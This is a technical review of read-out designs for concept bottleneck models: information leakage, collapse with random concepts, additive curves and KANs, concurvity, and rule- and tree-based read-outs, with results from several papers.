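*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so removing all leakage would leave models too inaccurate to be useful. It also argues that the evidence that leakage makes models less interpretable is inconclusive. A leaky model still gives a partial explanation, much as a doctor may explain a diagnosis by naming some of her reasons. It can also respond well to corrections if its training rewards this.

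The argument is reasonable for incomplete lists, but it doesn't apply to a read-out of the wrong form. In the dog-and-car example, the list is complete because the two concepts determine the output exactly. Training the model to respond well to interventions would not fix the problem either. Once a person replaces both scores with the true values, the read-out receives hard concepts, and no choice of weights can be right in all four cases. In this example, a better read-out removes the need for leakage without reducing accuracy.

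### When the concept layer drops out

A concept layer can also lose its meaning without joint training, because a linear encoder followed by a linear read-out is equivalent to a single linear map. Let $h$ be the embedding of an image, with $d$ numbers, let $W_c$ be the encoder's matrix, with one row for each of $k$ concepts, and let $W_F$ be the read-out's matrix:

$$z = W_F(W_c h) + b = (W_F W_c)h + b$$

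The only restriction that the concepts can impose is on which matrices the product $W_F W_c$ can reach.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove how weak this restriction is. Suppose that nobody trains the concept layer at all and that every entry of $W_c$ is an independent random draw from a normal distribution. Take any linear classifier $w^\top h + b$ on the embedding, and let a linear read-out of the random "concepts" approximate it as well as possible. The expected squared error $E(k)$ satisfies

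$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction. With half as many random concepts as embedding dimensions, the bound is already half of its starting value. With as many concepts as dimensions, the read-out can reproduce the original classifier exactly.

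A weighted sum of the concept scores is the same as a weighted sum of the rows of $W_c$, applied to $h$, so the read-out can reproduce the part of $w$ that lies in the span of those rows. If the $k$ rows are random, they span a random $k$-dimensional subspace, which contains on average a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. The error comes from the remaining $1 - k/d$, which the embeddings can multiply by at most $\lambda_{\max}$. If $k \ge d$, the rows span the whole space and the error is zero. The theorem is stated for one logit, but it applies to each class in turn.

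This explains how Tapli and colleagues got above 85% accuracy on the 100-class dataset ImageNet100 with meaningless concepts. They used 2,500 random strings as concepts, more than the 2,048 dimensions of the embeddings from their image network, ResNet-50. They fitted each row of the concept layer to the similarity scores that a vision-language model gives to an image and a string, so the layer was not purely random, but the collapse only requires that the rows span the space. A linear classifier trained directly on the embeddings scored 91.30%, so using the strings lowered accuracy, probably because of the penalties that keep the read-out's weights small and sparse.

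Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that even fewer random concepts may be enough. A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to a trained, frozen network, usually just before the final classifier. Researchers often suppose that the network's activations, though described by $d$ numbers, lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. If so, the number of random concepts needed to preserve the information in the activations depends on the shape of this surface and can be much smaller than $d$.

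They make this exact for a flat surface, where every embedding is $h = Uu$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and a list $u$ of only $m$ numbers. The concept scores are $c = \sigma(Ph)$, where $P$ is a random matrix with at least $m$ rows and $\sigma$ is an invertible function such as the S-shaped $\tanh$. A read-out can recover the embedding from these meaningless scores by undoing $\sigma$ to get $PUu$, multiplying by the pseudo-inverse of $PU$ to get $u$, and multiplying by $U$ to get $h$. It can then apply the original classifier to $h$ and produce the original output for every input.

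If the read-out is purely linear, the collapse can happen only if the encoder is linear too, but a read-out flexible enough to undo $\sigma$ makes it possible even when the encoder contains a non-linear step. So replacing the weighted sum with an unrestricted neural network would not make the concepts more meaningful, and could make them easier to ignore.

Srivastava and colleagues respond by limiting the number of effective concepts, which are the concepts the read-out uses for a decision. If only five concepts can contribute to a class, the read-out cannot rebuild a 2,048-dimensional classifier from random directions. With five effective concepts, their model beat the others by 4.27 to 51.09 points across five benchmarks. Averaged over several limits, its smallest lead was only 0.45 points. Accuracy without such a limit is a poor basis for comparing CBMs, since some of it may have nothing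 to do with the concepts.

### What a non-linear encoder fixes

Tapli and colleagues try to prevent the collapse with a non-linear step inside the encoder. In their equations and experiments, the read-out is still a weighted sum, so the model would fail on "Either Dog or Car" even with a perfect encoder. In the abstract, however, they place the step "between concept activations and the classifier", which would make the read-out non-linear.

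The change prevents the encoder and the read-out from being multiplied into a single matrix. It also makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. On ImageNet100, replacing relevant concepts with random strings barely changed the linear model's accuracy but lowered the non-linear model's by roughly 25 points.

The non-linear model scored about 85% with relevant concepts, so it must still have scored about 60% with random strings, on a task where guessing would score 1%. The encoder's training may explain this. Its targets are the vision-language model's similarity scores, each of which is a weighted sum of the entries in that model's image embedding, with the string's embedding as the weights. An encoder that matched its targets perfectly would therefore output 2,500 projections of that image embedding, and a linear read-out could use them to classify images as before. The non-linear step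 blocks the shortcut through ResNet-50's embedding but not the one through the vision-language model's.

Accuracy also suffers with relevant concepts:

| Encoder | Without teacher | With teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

Tapli and colleagues train the read-out to predict the correct classes and to match the logits of a teacher, a linear classifier trained directly on the image embeddings. This recovers 3.3 of the 5.7 points lost with the non-linear encoder. But the teacher doesn't use concepts, so this training pushes the read-out to use whatever information in the scores best reproduces the teacher's logits. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that these models still need checking for leakage.

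They also offer a way to detect irrelevant concepts before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, convert them to proportions that add up to 1, and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts dominate. With scores from a vision-language model called SAIL, the average entropy on ImageNet100 was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.57 for random strings, close to the maximum of 4.61. The test works much worse with other models. With CLIP, probably the most common choice for CBMs, the entropy on ImageNet100 was 4.479 for relevant concepts and 4.480 for terms from Roman law. On the CUB-200 bird photographs, the legal terms had a lower entropy with CLIP than the birds' own attributes.

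Even sensible concepts can have unfaithful scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concept labels as well as possible on the images people will use the model for. They identify two ways this can fail without leakage. If the layer learns its concepts from a separate dataset, the same concept may look different there. If a vision-language model supplies the labels, its random errors tend to cancel out, but its consistent ones do not. For example, a model that always labels "sky" and "clouds" together will teach the encoder to treat them as one concept.

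### Telling a wrong formula from missing concepts

A linear read-out may perform badly because its formula is wrong or because the list of concepts is incomplete, and a different read-out helps only if the formula is wrong. To find out, one can fit a linear read-out and a flexible one, such as a small neural network, on the true concept labels instead of the encoder's predictions, and measure both on held-out examples. One can then refit the linear read-out on the encoder's predicted scores and measure it again.

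| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| On true labels, the flexible read-out is much better than the linear one | The formula is wrong |
| On true labels, even the flexible read-out is poor | Concepts are missing, or the labels are too coarse or noisy |
| The linear read-out is worse on predicted scores than on true labels | The encoder makes mistakes |
| The linear read-out is better on predicted scores than on true labels | The scores leak |

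More than one of these can be true at once. In the dog-and-car example, a flexible read-out of the true labels would reach 100% accuracy and a linear one at most 75%, so the formula is wrong. The linear read-out reaches 100% on the predicted scores, so those scores must carry information that the labels do not. The shapes experiment in *Neural Concept Verifier* also compared the two read-outs on true labels.

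If the labels are hard and there are only a few concepts, a lookup table can replace the neural network. For each combination of labels, the table outputs the most common class among the examples with that combination. No other read-out of the same labels can classify those examples more accurately. With ten concepts the table has 1,024 rows, which is manageable given enough data. With 112 concepts most rows would be empty, so a neural network or similar model is needed instead. If that model performs poorly, it might only need more examples.

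The table also shows where to look for missing concepts. If two photographs have identical concept labels but belong to different classes, no read-out of any form can classify both correctly. Either somebody mislabelled one of them or they differ in a way that the list of concepts doesn't cover. Comparing the two photographs may be enough to identify the missing concept.

The comparison can miss a wrong formula if the cases that reveal it are rare, as in COCOLogic-V2, so comparing the read-outs on near misses is also worthwhile. The comparison reveals little on CUB-200 with majority-vote labels, because a weighted sum is enough there.

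The main obstacle is that many CBMs have no true concept labels. Labels from a vision-language model are not a safe substitute, because its consistent errors would affect both read-outs and could look like missing concepts. Somebody would have to label a sample by hand, including enough rare concept combinations to show whether the concepts interact.

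## Can each concept be given its own curve?

The smallest change to a weighted sum is to replace each weight with a curve:

$$z = b + s_1(c_1) + s_2(c_2) + \dots + s_k(c_k)$$

Here $s_i$ is the shape function of concept $i$, the curve that gives the concept's contribution to the logit $z$ at each score. A read-out of this form is an additive read-out, and a linear read-out is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Statisticians have used the same formula on tabular data since the 1980s and call it a generalised additive model.

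An additive read-out keeps much of what makes a weighted sum easy to read. The contributions and the constant still add up exactly to the logit. If a person corrects a concept's score from 0.2 to 1, the logit changes by $s(1) - s(0.2)$, where $s$ is that concept's curve, whatever the other scores are. Each concept now has a plot instead of a single number, but the read-out can represent thresholds, saturation and U-shapes.

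### Ways to build the curves

The first additive models used splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes the original fitting method, which cycles through the inputs and refits each curve to whatever the other curves leave unexplained. Later models build each curve from many shallow decision trees, which capture sudden jumps better than splines do.

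A neural additive model represents each curve with a small neural network that takes a concept's score and returns its contribution to the output. In Barbiero's description, each pair of concept and output has its own network. Gradient descent trains all the networks at once, so they can be trained together with a concept encoder.

Giving each concept its own network makes the model large when there are many concepts, since a typical network has about 6,400 parameters. In *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022) instead train one network that computes 100 shared curves, and each concept's curve is a weighted mixture of these. For a bird dataset with 278 concepts, this cuts the model from 2.3 million parameters to 0.5 million.

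A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) has a learned curve on every connection between its nodes, where an ordinary network has a weight. A single KAN layer that runs from concepts to classes is therefore an additive read-out, with one curve for each pair of concept and class. The curves can be sums of triangles:

$$s(c) = a_1B_1(c) + a_2B_2(c) + \dots + a_MB_M(c)$$

Each triangle $B_m$ has a height of 1 at its own grid point and falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring grid points. Training sets the coefficients $a_m$. Suppose the grid points are 0, 0.5 and 1, the coefficients are 2, 0 and 2, and the concept score is 0.25:

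| Grid point | Coefficient | Height of triangle at 0.25 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Contribution** | | | **1** |

The result is the same as plotting the coefficients at their grid points and joining them with straight lines. This curve is a V with its lowest point at 0.5, so it could represent the U-shaped effect of body weight that a weighted sum misses.

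### How much accuracy curves add

Radenovic and colleagues compared several read-outs applied to scores for 278 bird attributes, such as "orange legs" and "needle-shaped beak". They used the CUB-200 photographs and iNaturalist Birds, a harder dataset with 1,486 species.

| Read-out | CUB-200 | iNaturalist Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.5% | 39.3% |
| Curves, separate networks | 76.3% | 41.9% |
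| Curves, shared network | 76.8% | 42.3% |
| Curves and all pairs of concepts | 77.7% | 46.8% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 76.8% | 45.8% |

On CUB-200, giving each attribute its own curve closes the whole gap between the linear read-out and the unrestricted network. On iNaturalist Birds, it closes 3.0 points of the 6.5-point gap, and the rest seems to depend on combinations of attributes. Sharing each attribute's curve across all species also makes these models easier to read, since only the weight that multiplies the curve varies by species.

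### f-CBM

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of curves inside a concept bottleneck. Its model, f-CBM, takes inputs that combine an image with text. The vision-language model CLIP turns both into embeddings, a concept layer turns the embeddings into concept scores, and a single KAN layer with triangular curves turns the scores into classes. All of these parts train jointly.

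Moreau and colleagues use curves because a read-out of the wrong form can cause leakage. f-CBM has a second defence, a leakage loss, which estimates the concepts-task leakage of each concept and penalises the square of that estimate. The estimate uses smoothed distributions of the scores, because sorting the scores into bins would leave no gradient for training. The penalty starts at zero and grows during training, so that the encoder can learn the concepts first.

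Moreau and colleagues used four datasets:

- N24News contains news articles with photographs. They kept four categories (sports, music, food and technology) and 195 concepts.
- For CUB-200 they kept 15 species and 112 concepts, and generated text descriptions from each photograph's attributes.
- AG News and DBpedia contain only text.

The concepts for N24News were generated by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a language model, and their labels are similarities between the embeddings of a concept and those of an article's text and image. A low concept error on this dataset therefore means agreement with the embedding models rather than with human labels. On CUB-200, the descriptions come from the attributes that the model has to predict, so they already contain part of the answer.

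With the smaller of two CLIP versions, f-CBM scored 97.7% on N24News and 79.3% on the birds. Three other CBMs, all with linear read-outs, scored between 97.3% and 98.3% on N24News and between 66.2% and 70.2% on the birds. A fine-tuned CLIP without concepts scored 98.5% and 91.3%. Moreau and colleagues write that f-CBM leaks the least on every dataset with both versions of CLIP. There is one clear exception in their results. On the birds with the larger CLIP, a CBM whose encoder and read-out were trained independently leaked about half as much as f-CBM.

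These comparisons change both the read-out and the loss. To separate their effects, Moreau and colleagues ran an ablation on N24News with the smaller CLIP, adding or removing one component at a time. Leakage here means concepts-task leakage as a share of the total uncertainty about the class.

| Change | Accuracy | Concept error | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear read-out → KAN layer | 98.11% → 98.04% | 0.220 → 0.107 | 0.208 → 0.145 |
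| No leakage loss → leakage loss | 98.18% → 97.97% | 0.170 → 0.158 | 0.279 → 0.075 |

The curves halved the concept error, so the concept scores stayed closer to their labels, and the leakage loss removed most of the leakage. Accuracy hardly changed.

The two rows have the same averages in every column, which suggests that each figure is an average over models with and without the other component. If so, and if the model with both components is the one in the main results (concept error 0.079, leakage 0.005), subtraction gives the figures for all four models:

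| Read-out | Leakage loss | Concept error | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| KAN | No | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Linear | Yes | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| KAN | Yes | 0.08 | 0.005 |

On this reconstruction, curves alone did not reduce leakage. The leakage loss alone roughly halved it but raised concept error, and only the combination nearly eliminated it. One possible explanation is that a linear read-out needs some of the extra information to classify well, so a penalty can remove that information with little harm to performance only once the read-out can classify well without it. However, the reconstruction depends on both assumptions, and all the figures come from a single dataset.

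N24News is also a weak test of whether concepts have curved effects. The independently trained CBM fitted its linear read-out to the concept labels and still scored 97.3%, so a weighted sum is nearly enough. Curves could matter more on the birds, where f-CBM beat the same model by 13 points. But f-CBM's leakage loss and joint training may also have contributed to that gain, and the ablation did not cover the birds.

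The N24News read-out has 780 curves, one for each pairing of its 195 concepts and four classes. For the sports class, the curves for "athletic performance" and "championships" rise and then level off at high scores, while those for concepts that belong to other classes are flat or falling. The levelling off could be real saturation, or it could come from a shortage of high-scoring examples, because only examples with scores near a grid point train that point's coefficient. When Radenovic and colleagues trained 100 neural additive models on the same house-price data with different random seeds, the curves diverged most where there were few examples.

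Moreau and colleagues also replaced predicted scores in the N24News models with the concept labels. f-CBM was the only one of the four CBMs whose accuracy kept improving as they replaced more scores. This is good evidence that its scores depend less on leaked information, but the test was of the whole design, so it doesn't show whether the curves contributed.

### A yes-or-no concept has no curve

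A hard score uses only two points of its curve, so a straight line can always replace the curve:

$$s(c) = s(0) + [s(1) - s(0)]\,c$$

On hard concepts, every additive read-out is therefore linear, however elaborate its curves are.

*Towards Interpretable PolSAR Image Classification* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) classifies land cover from satellite radar images, using concepts that describe how a surface scatters radio waves. For example, "double-bounce scattering dominant" is typical of places where walls meet the ground. The concept labels are all 0 or 1. The read-out uses KAN layers, and the paper gives a formula for each type of land. The formula for mountains includes the term $-0.31\sin(0.96c_2 + 8.39)$, which equals −0.27 when the concept $c_2$ is absent and −0.02 when it is present. If the concept can only be 0 or 1, the sine is equivalent to a constant of −0.27 plus a weight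 of about 0.24 on the concept.

A curve can make a difference only when concept scores are graded, and how to interpret it depends on what the scores measure. Some concepts, such as body weight or the narrowing of a joint, have real degrees, so the curve can describe how the output depends on the concept. But "crested head" is closer to a yes-or-no property, and a score of 0.6 usually means that the encoder is unsure.

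Uncertainty about whether a concept is present can be enough to make its curve non-linear. Suppose that 90% of crested birds in a collection are cardinals, as are 10% of birds without crests. If the crest score $p$ is a well-calibrated probability and carries no other information, the probability of a cardinal is $0.1 + 0.8p$. The logit of this probability rises by 0.32 when $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.6, but by 0.68 when $p$ goes from 0.9 to 1. The best shape function is therefore curved, even though a bird either has a crest or doesn't. It would be wrong to conclude from the curve that a slightly larger crest matters more on birds with large crests.

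This probably explains part of the 2.3-point gain from curves on CUB-200. The attribute labels there are yes-or-no, so curves would have changed nothing if the read-out had received the labels themselves. The gain must come from gradations in the predicted scores, which may reflect the attribute detectors' confidence or differences of degree that the labels do not record.

Leakage is another possibility. In the earlier example of a leaky model for the rule "Either Dog or Car", the dog score was different in each of the four cases. From the lowest score to the highest, the correct answers are no, yes, no and yes, so a curve that goes up, down and up again could give the correct answer from the dog score alone. Flexible curves can therefore make leaked information easier to use, and a zigzag with no plausible meaning is a reason to check the scores for leakage.

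Early in f-CBM's training, for example, the scores for "athletic performance" differed between articles on food, music and technology, although athletics should matter equally little to all three. Later, after the concept error had fallen and the leakage loss had taken effect, the three score distributions became nearly identical.

### Overlapping concepts

Even if the scores are clean, the data may not determine the curves. The simplest ambiguity is that adding 1 to one curve and subtracting 1 from another changes no output. This is harmless and can be removed by subtracting each curve's average contribution from the curve and adding it to the constant.

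Correlated concepts are a bigger problem. Suppose that every bird in the training data with a red belly also has a red breast, and vice versa. Then a weight of 2 on "red belly" and 0 on "red breast" gives the same outputs on that data as weights of 5 and −3. In the second version, a red breast seems to count against the species. If a person intervenes by changing "red breast" from 1 to 0 and leaves "red belly" at 1, the logit rises by 3 in the second version and stays the same in the first.

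This already happens in weighted sums. Curves make it more common, because concepts can now duplicate one another through non-linear relationships too. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, demonstrate this with an input that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and a second input that is the absolute value of the first. The two are uncorrelated, but a V-shaped curve on the first reproduces the second exactly. The general name for the problem is concurvity. It occurs when some set of curves, not all zero, cancels out on every example:

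$$g_0 + g_1(c_1) + \dots + g_k(c_k) = 0$$

Adding any multiple of these curves to a fitted model changes its explanation without changing its outputs on those examples.

Siems and colleagues reduce concurvity by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the average size of the correlation between the contributions of two inputs, taken over all pairs:

$$\lambda \times \text{average of } |\text{Corr}(s_i(c_i),\, s_j(c_j))|$$

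They tested the penalty on California house prices by training neural additive models from 60 random starting points. Without the penalty, the number of households and the population size had large contributions that mostly cancelled out. With it, both contributions were small, and the importance of each input varied less between runs. The typical prediction error rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64.

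The penalty makes the curves more consistent, but it cannot recover information missing from the data. When two inputs were identical, the penalised models arbitrarily used one and ignored the other. For the belly and breast, this would produce a tidy explanation in which only one of them matters.

Zhang, Martinelli and John base their criticism of additive models on cases like this. In one simulation, the outcome depends directly on three variables, one of which is a noisy copy of the square of a fourth. A neural additive model with the three true causes had an error of 0.528. Replacing the noisy copy with the fourth variable gave an error of 0.539, so the two explanations were almost equally accurate. In another simulation, the penalty made the curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other non-linearly, and the separate effect of each input was still hard to see.

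They conclude that researchers should be more cautious about calling such models interpretable, and that experts should see several well-fitting models instead of one. Radenovic and colleagues are right that the curves describe exactly how a given model computes its output, which is enough for someone who wants to predict or audit that model. But someone who wants to learn about birds or patients from the curves also needs to know whether a model with different curves would fit as well. CBMs with many related concepts, such as the 195 in N24News, seem especially prone to this problem.

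### Combinations remain out of reach

Giving each concept its own curve does not let an additive read-out represent a rule such as "Either Dog or Car". With hard concepts, the read-out is still a weighted sum, which cannot represent the rule. Graded scores don't help, because the same proof holds for any low and high score of each concept, with the curves' values in place of the weights.

The usual remedy is to add terms for pairs of concepts:

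$$z = b + \sum_i s_i(c_i) + \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}(c_i, c_j)$$

For two hard concepts, the extra term is a single number, their interaction. For graded scores, it is a surface, usually displayed as a heat map. One such term is enough for "Either Dog or Car", but the effect of correcting the dog score then depends on the car score, so a single curve can't show that effect.

The 278 bird attributes form 38,503 pairs. Adding all of them to the iNaturalist model of Radenovic and colleagues raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but it increased the model's size from 0.5 million parameters to 66 million and made it about 200 times slower. It also produced too many heat maps for anyone to inspect.

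Most practical models therefore select a few pairs of concepts. Zhang, Martinelli and John describe one method that fits the single curves first, then repeatedly adds whichever pair most reduces the remaining error. This keeps the explanation short if a few pairs account for most of the interactions. The method would find nothing in a three-way XOR where all combinations of concept values are equally likely, because no pair of concepts helps predict the output without the third.

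Real data can contain interactions among more than two inputs. When Radenovic and colleagues predicted forest type from measurements such as elevation, accuracy was 73.7% with a separate curve for each measurement, 89.1% with functions of pairs and 96.3% with functions of triples, close to the 96.9% of an unrestricted network. They don't consider triples interpretable because they are too hard to visualise.

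Stacking KAN layers is another way to capture combinations, but it gives up the single curve per concept. In a second layer, each curve acts on a sum of contributions from several concepts. For example, if the first layer computes $c_1 - c_2$ and the second squares it, the result is

$$(c_1 - c_2)^2 = c_1^2 - 2c_1c_2 + c_2^2$$

For hard concepts, which are either 0 or 1, $c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2$ is exactly XOR. The term $-2c_1c_2$ is an interaction, so the output can't be written as a curve for $c_1$ plus a curve for $c_2$. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) can represent such interactions by adding a second layer of curves. The theorem behind them shows that any continuous function of $n$ inputs between 0 and 1 equals a sum of curves applied to sums of curves, so two layers can in principle represent any continuous read-out. A person can still plot the curve on each connection, but a concept's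 curves then show its contributions to unnamed hidden nodes.

The radar model of Zhang, Han and colleagues has two KAN layers between concepts and classes, with 16 hidden nodes. The formulas in the paper are sums of terms that each involve a single concept, and such a sum cannot in general equal a two-layer network. The paper does not explain how it gets the formulas from the network, so it is safer to treat them as approximations. There is also little sign that the KAN layers improved the model. Using them in place of an ordinary neural network raised average accuracy from 97.07% to 97.28%, and a parallel branch of the model classifies directly from image features without using the concepts.

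## Can combinations of concepts be written as rules or decision trees?

Stacked layers of curves can represent "Either Dog or Car", but nobody can read the rule off them. A decision tree states the combination directly. It tests one concept at a time, and the result of each test determines the next test, until the path ends at a leaf, which holds an output. A tree with four leaves is enough here:

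- Is there a dog?
  - Yes. Is there a car?
    - Yes: output "no"
    - No: output "yes"
  - No. Is there a car?
    - Yes: output "yes"
    - No: output "no"

Two leaves output "yes". Joining the tests on each of those paths with AND, and then joining the two paths with OR, gives a rule with two clauses:

$$(\text{dog AND NOT car}) \text{ OR } (\text{car AND NOT dog})$$

Trees and rules of this form can represent any function of hard concepts, but some functions need very long ones. "At least three of five symptoms" takes a tree with 20 leaves or a rule with ten clauses, although a weighted sum can make the same decision with five equal weights. An XOR of ten concepts takes 1,024 leaves or 512 clauses. Trees and rules are shorter when a few concepts decide most cases than when many concepts each contribute a little.

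### Fitting a tree to concept scores

The most common algorithm, CART, grows a tree from the top. It starts with all the training examples in one group, tries every available test, keeps the one that best separates the classes, and repeats this inside each of the two resulting groups. A hard concept offers one test, while a soft score can be tested against any threshold. Entropy is a common measure of how mixed a group is. If a fraction $m$ of the group belongs to the class "yes", its entropy in bits is

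$$H(m) = -m\log_2 m - (1-m)\log_2(1-m)$$

A group's entropy is 1 bit when it is evenly split between two classes and 0 when all its members belong to the same class. The information gain of a test is the group's entropy minus the average entropy of the two groups the test creates, weighted by their sizes. Suppose half the birds in a collection are cardinals, including 90% of those with crests and 10% of those without. Testing for a crest lowers the entropy from 1 bit to an average of 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits.

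The tree stops growing at a maximum depth or a minimum number of examples per leaf, and each leaf outputs the most common class among its training examples. The explanation for a new photograph is the path it follows, such as "crested head, red belly, no hooked bill". *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) calls such an explanation sufficient, because any two inputs with the same path get the same output. A person can also see from the path which corrections could matter. Correcting a concept on the path sends the photograph down another branch, and correcting any other concept has no effect.

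CART chooses each test greedily, by its immediate gain, so it can miss an XOR. If the four dog-and-car cases are equally common, half the photographs with a dog are in the "yes" class, and so are half of those without. Testing for a dog therefore gains nothing, and neither does testing for a car. A tree that stops when no test helps would have a single leaf and an accuracy of 50%, worse than the 75% that a linear read-out can reach. If CART has to keep splitting and the list includes 100 irrelevant concepts, it will probably split on one of those, because some will seem slightly informative by chance.

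The alternative is to search over whole trees. Schwartz and colleagues found that exact search scored much better than greedy splitting on two of three problems similar to XOR, and slightly worse on the third. But finding the best tree is computationally hard in general, and their search ran out of memory on the two largest of their 20 datasets, each with around 10,000 examples.

A tree can also approximate an already trained network. In 2021, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili trained classifiers to detect concepts in a network's activations, then fitted a tree that predicted the network's outputs from those concepts. Because they fitted the tree to the outputs and not to the true classes, it describes the network's behaviour, including its mistakes. A poor match suggests that the network uses information missing from the list of concepts. The original network still makes every decision, unlike in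 designs that use a tree as the read-out.

### Formulas taken from a neural network

Neural networks often classify better than trees of a readable size. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of neural networks that take concept scores as input and provide logical formulas that describe their outputs. In one of the paper's examples, the formula "snow AND tree" for the class "wolf" would reveal that the training photographs of wolves shared a background.

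Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, built the best-known member of this family. It has a separate first layer for each class. Let $\gamma_j$ be the sum of the absolute weights that leave concept $j$ in that layer. The network turns these sums into shares of relevance that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}}$$

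A low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the relevance on a few concepts. The network divides each concept's share of the relevance by the largest share and multiplies the concept's score by the result, so concepts with small shares barely affect the output. The training loss includes the entropy of the shares, so the network learns to rely on few concepts.

The method builds the formula after training. It drops every concept whose relevance is less than half of the largest, rounds the remaining scores and the network's outputs to 0 or 1, and lists the combinations that occur in the data. Each combination with output 1 becomes a candidate clause. "Either Dog or Car" would have the two clauses given earlier. The method adds clauses in order of how many examples they cover, as long as this makes the formula more accurate on held-out data.

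| Dataset | Entropy-based network | Decision tree | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in intensive care | 79.1% | 77.5% | 77.8% |
| Electoral democracies | 94.5% | 85.6% | 94.5% |
| Odd or even digits | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| CUB-200 birds | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.1% |

The trees were limited in height to keep their rules about as long as the network's formulas, so larger trees might have closed some of the gap. The bird figures are comparable only with one another, not with results from other papers, such as the 84.4% that the ordinary network in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* scored on the same dataset.

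These accuracies are the network's, and the formula only approximates the network. Barbiero and colleagues therefore measure fidelity, which is how often the formula's output matches the network's. It was 79% for intensive care and above 90% for the other three datasets. Fidelity can be far lower when the list of concepts is incomplete. With 45 of the 112 usual bird concepts, *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a fidelity of 47%. The network's accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 55.6% for a decision tree and 42.4% for the formulas meant to explain the network.

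*LogicCBMs* (2025) avoids this step by training the logic as part of the model, so the model classifies by applying logical operations to the concepts.

### A rule for each input

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which uses neural networks to generate a new rule for each input. DCR represents each concept by a score between 0 and 1 and by an embedding, whose individual numbers have no meaning. For each class, one small network uses a concept's embedding to determine whether the concept is relevant, and another determines whether the rule should require the concept to be present or absent. DCR joins the relevant concepts with AND and evaluates the rule using only the scores.

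In their example, the rule for "banana" is "yellow AND NOT round", and "soft" is irrelevant. DCR evaluates it with fuzzy logic, which extends AND and NOT to graded scores. NOT turns a score $c$ into $1 - c$, and the version of AND in their experiments takes the minimum. If the scores are 0.9 for yellow and 0.2 for round, the output is

$$\min(0.9,\ 1 - 0.2) = 0.8$$

All these steps are differentiable, so DCR can be trained together with a concept encoder. Barbiero and colleagues report gains of up to 25% over other interpretable concept-based models on difficult benchmarks, including an XOR benchmark.

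A single AND cannot represent XOR, so DCR has to generate different rules for different photographs. It could use "dog AND NOT car" for a dog alone and "car AND NOT dog" for a car alone. If a photograph has both, either rule correctly gives "no", but it may give the wrong answer if the concept scores change. For example, suppose DCR generates "dog AND NOT car" for that photograph and a person then sets the dog score to 0. The correct answer becomes "yes", because only the car is left, but the rule still gives "no".

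The networks that generate the rules also take embeddings as input, which can contain more information than the concept scores. In principle, they could identify a cardinal from the embeddings, then generate the rule "red belly" for a red-bellied cardinal and "NOT red belly" for a red-bellied bird of another species. Every output would be correct and every rule easy to read, but the networks would be classifying the bird through their choice of rule. To give users an overview, DCR collects the rules generated for the training examples, rounds them to ordinary logic and joins them with OR. This would expose the contradictory belly rules, but DCR could still generate a different rule for a new photograph.

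The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), from *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024), limits this freedom by learning a finite set of rules during training. For each input, a selector chooses one rule, which CMR then evaluates on the concept scores. Users can read all the rules in advance and check properties automatically. For example, if every rule for "cardinal" includes "NOT hooked bill", CMR cannot classify a bird with a high hooked-bill score as a cardinal.

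CMR can represent "Either Dog or Car" with the rules "dog AND NOT car" and "car AND NOT dog". A user can verify from these rules that a photograph with both objects always gets a "no". But the rules alone don't guarantee a "yes" for a photograph with only a dog, because the selector might choose the car rule.

The paper also describes CMR as a universal binary classifier, which means it can represent any yes-or-no decision. This is only a modest advantage, because two rules, "dog" and "NOT dog", are enough for any decision if the selector always picks the one that gives the right answer. To understand how CMR decides, a user therefore has to examine the selector as well as the rules.

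| Read-out | What training produces | What a user can inspect before deployment | What a user learns only after a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Tests and leaves | The whole tree | Which path the input takes |
| Entropy-based network | A neural network, from which the method extracts formulas | The formulas and their average fidelity | Whether the formula agrees with the network on this input |
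| DCR | Networks that write rules | The rules for past examples | The rule for this input |
| CMR | A finite set of rules and a selector | Every rule | Which rule the selector chooses |

### Leaving difficult cases to a black box

A small tree can be readable but too inaccurate to use. Schwartz and colleagues keep the tree readable by having some of its leaves pass the input to a more accurate model that nobody can interpret. The tree alone determines which inputs are passed on, so a user can always see why an input was passed on.

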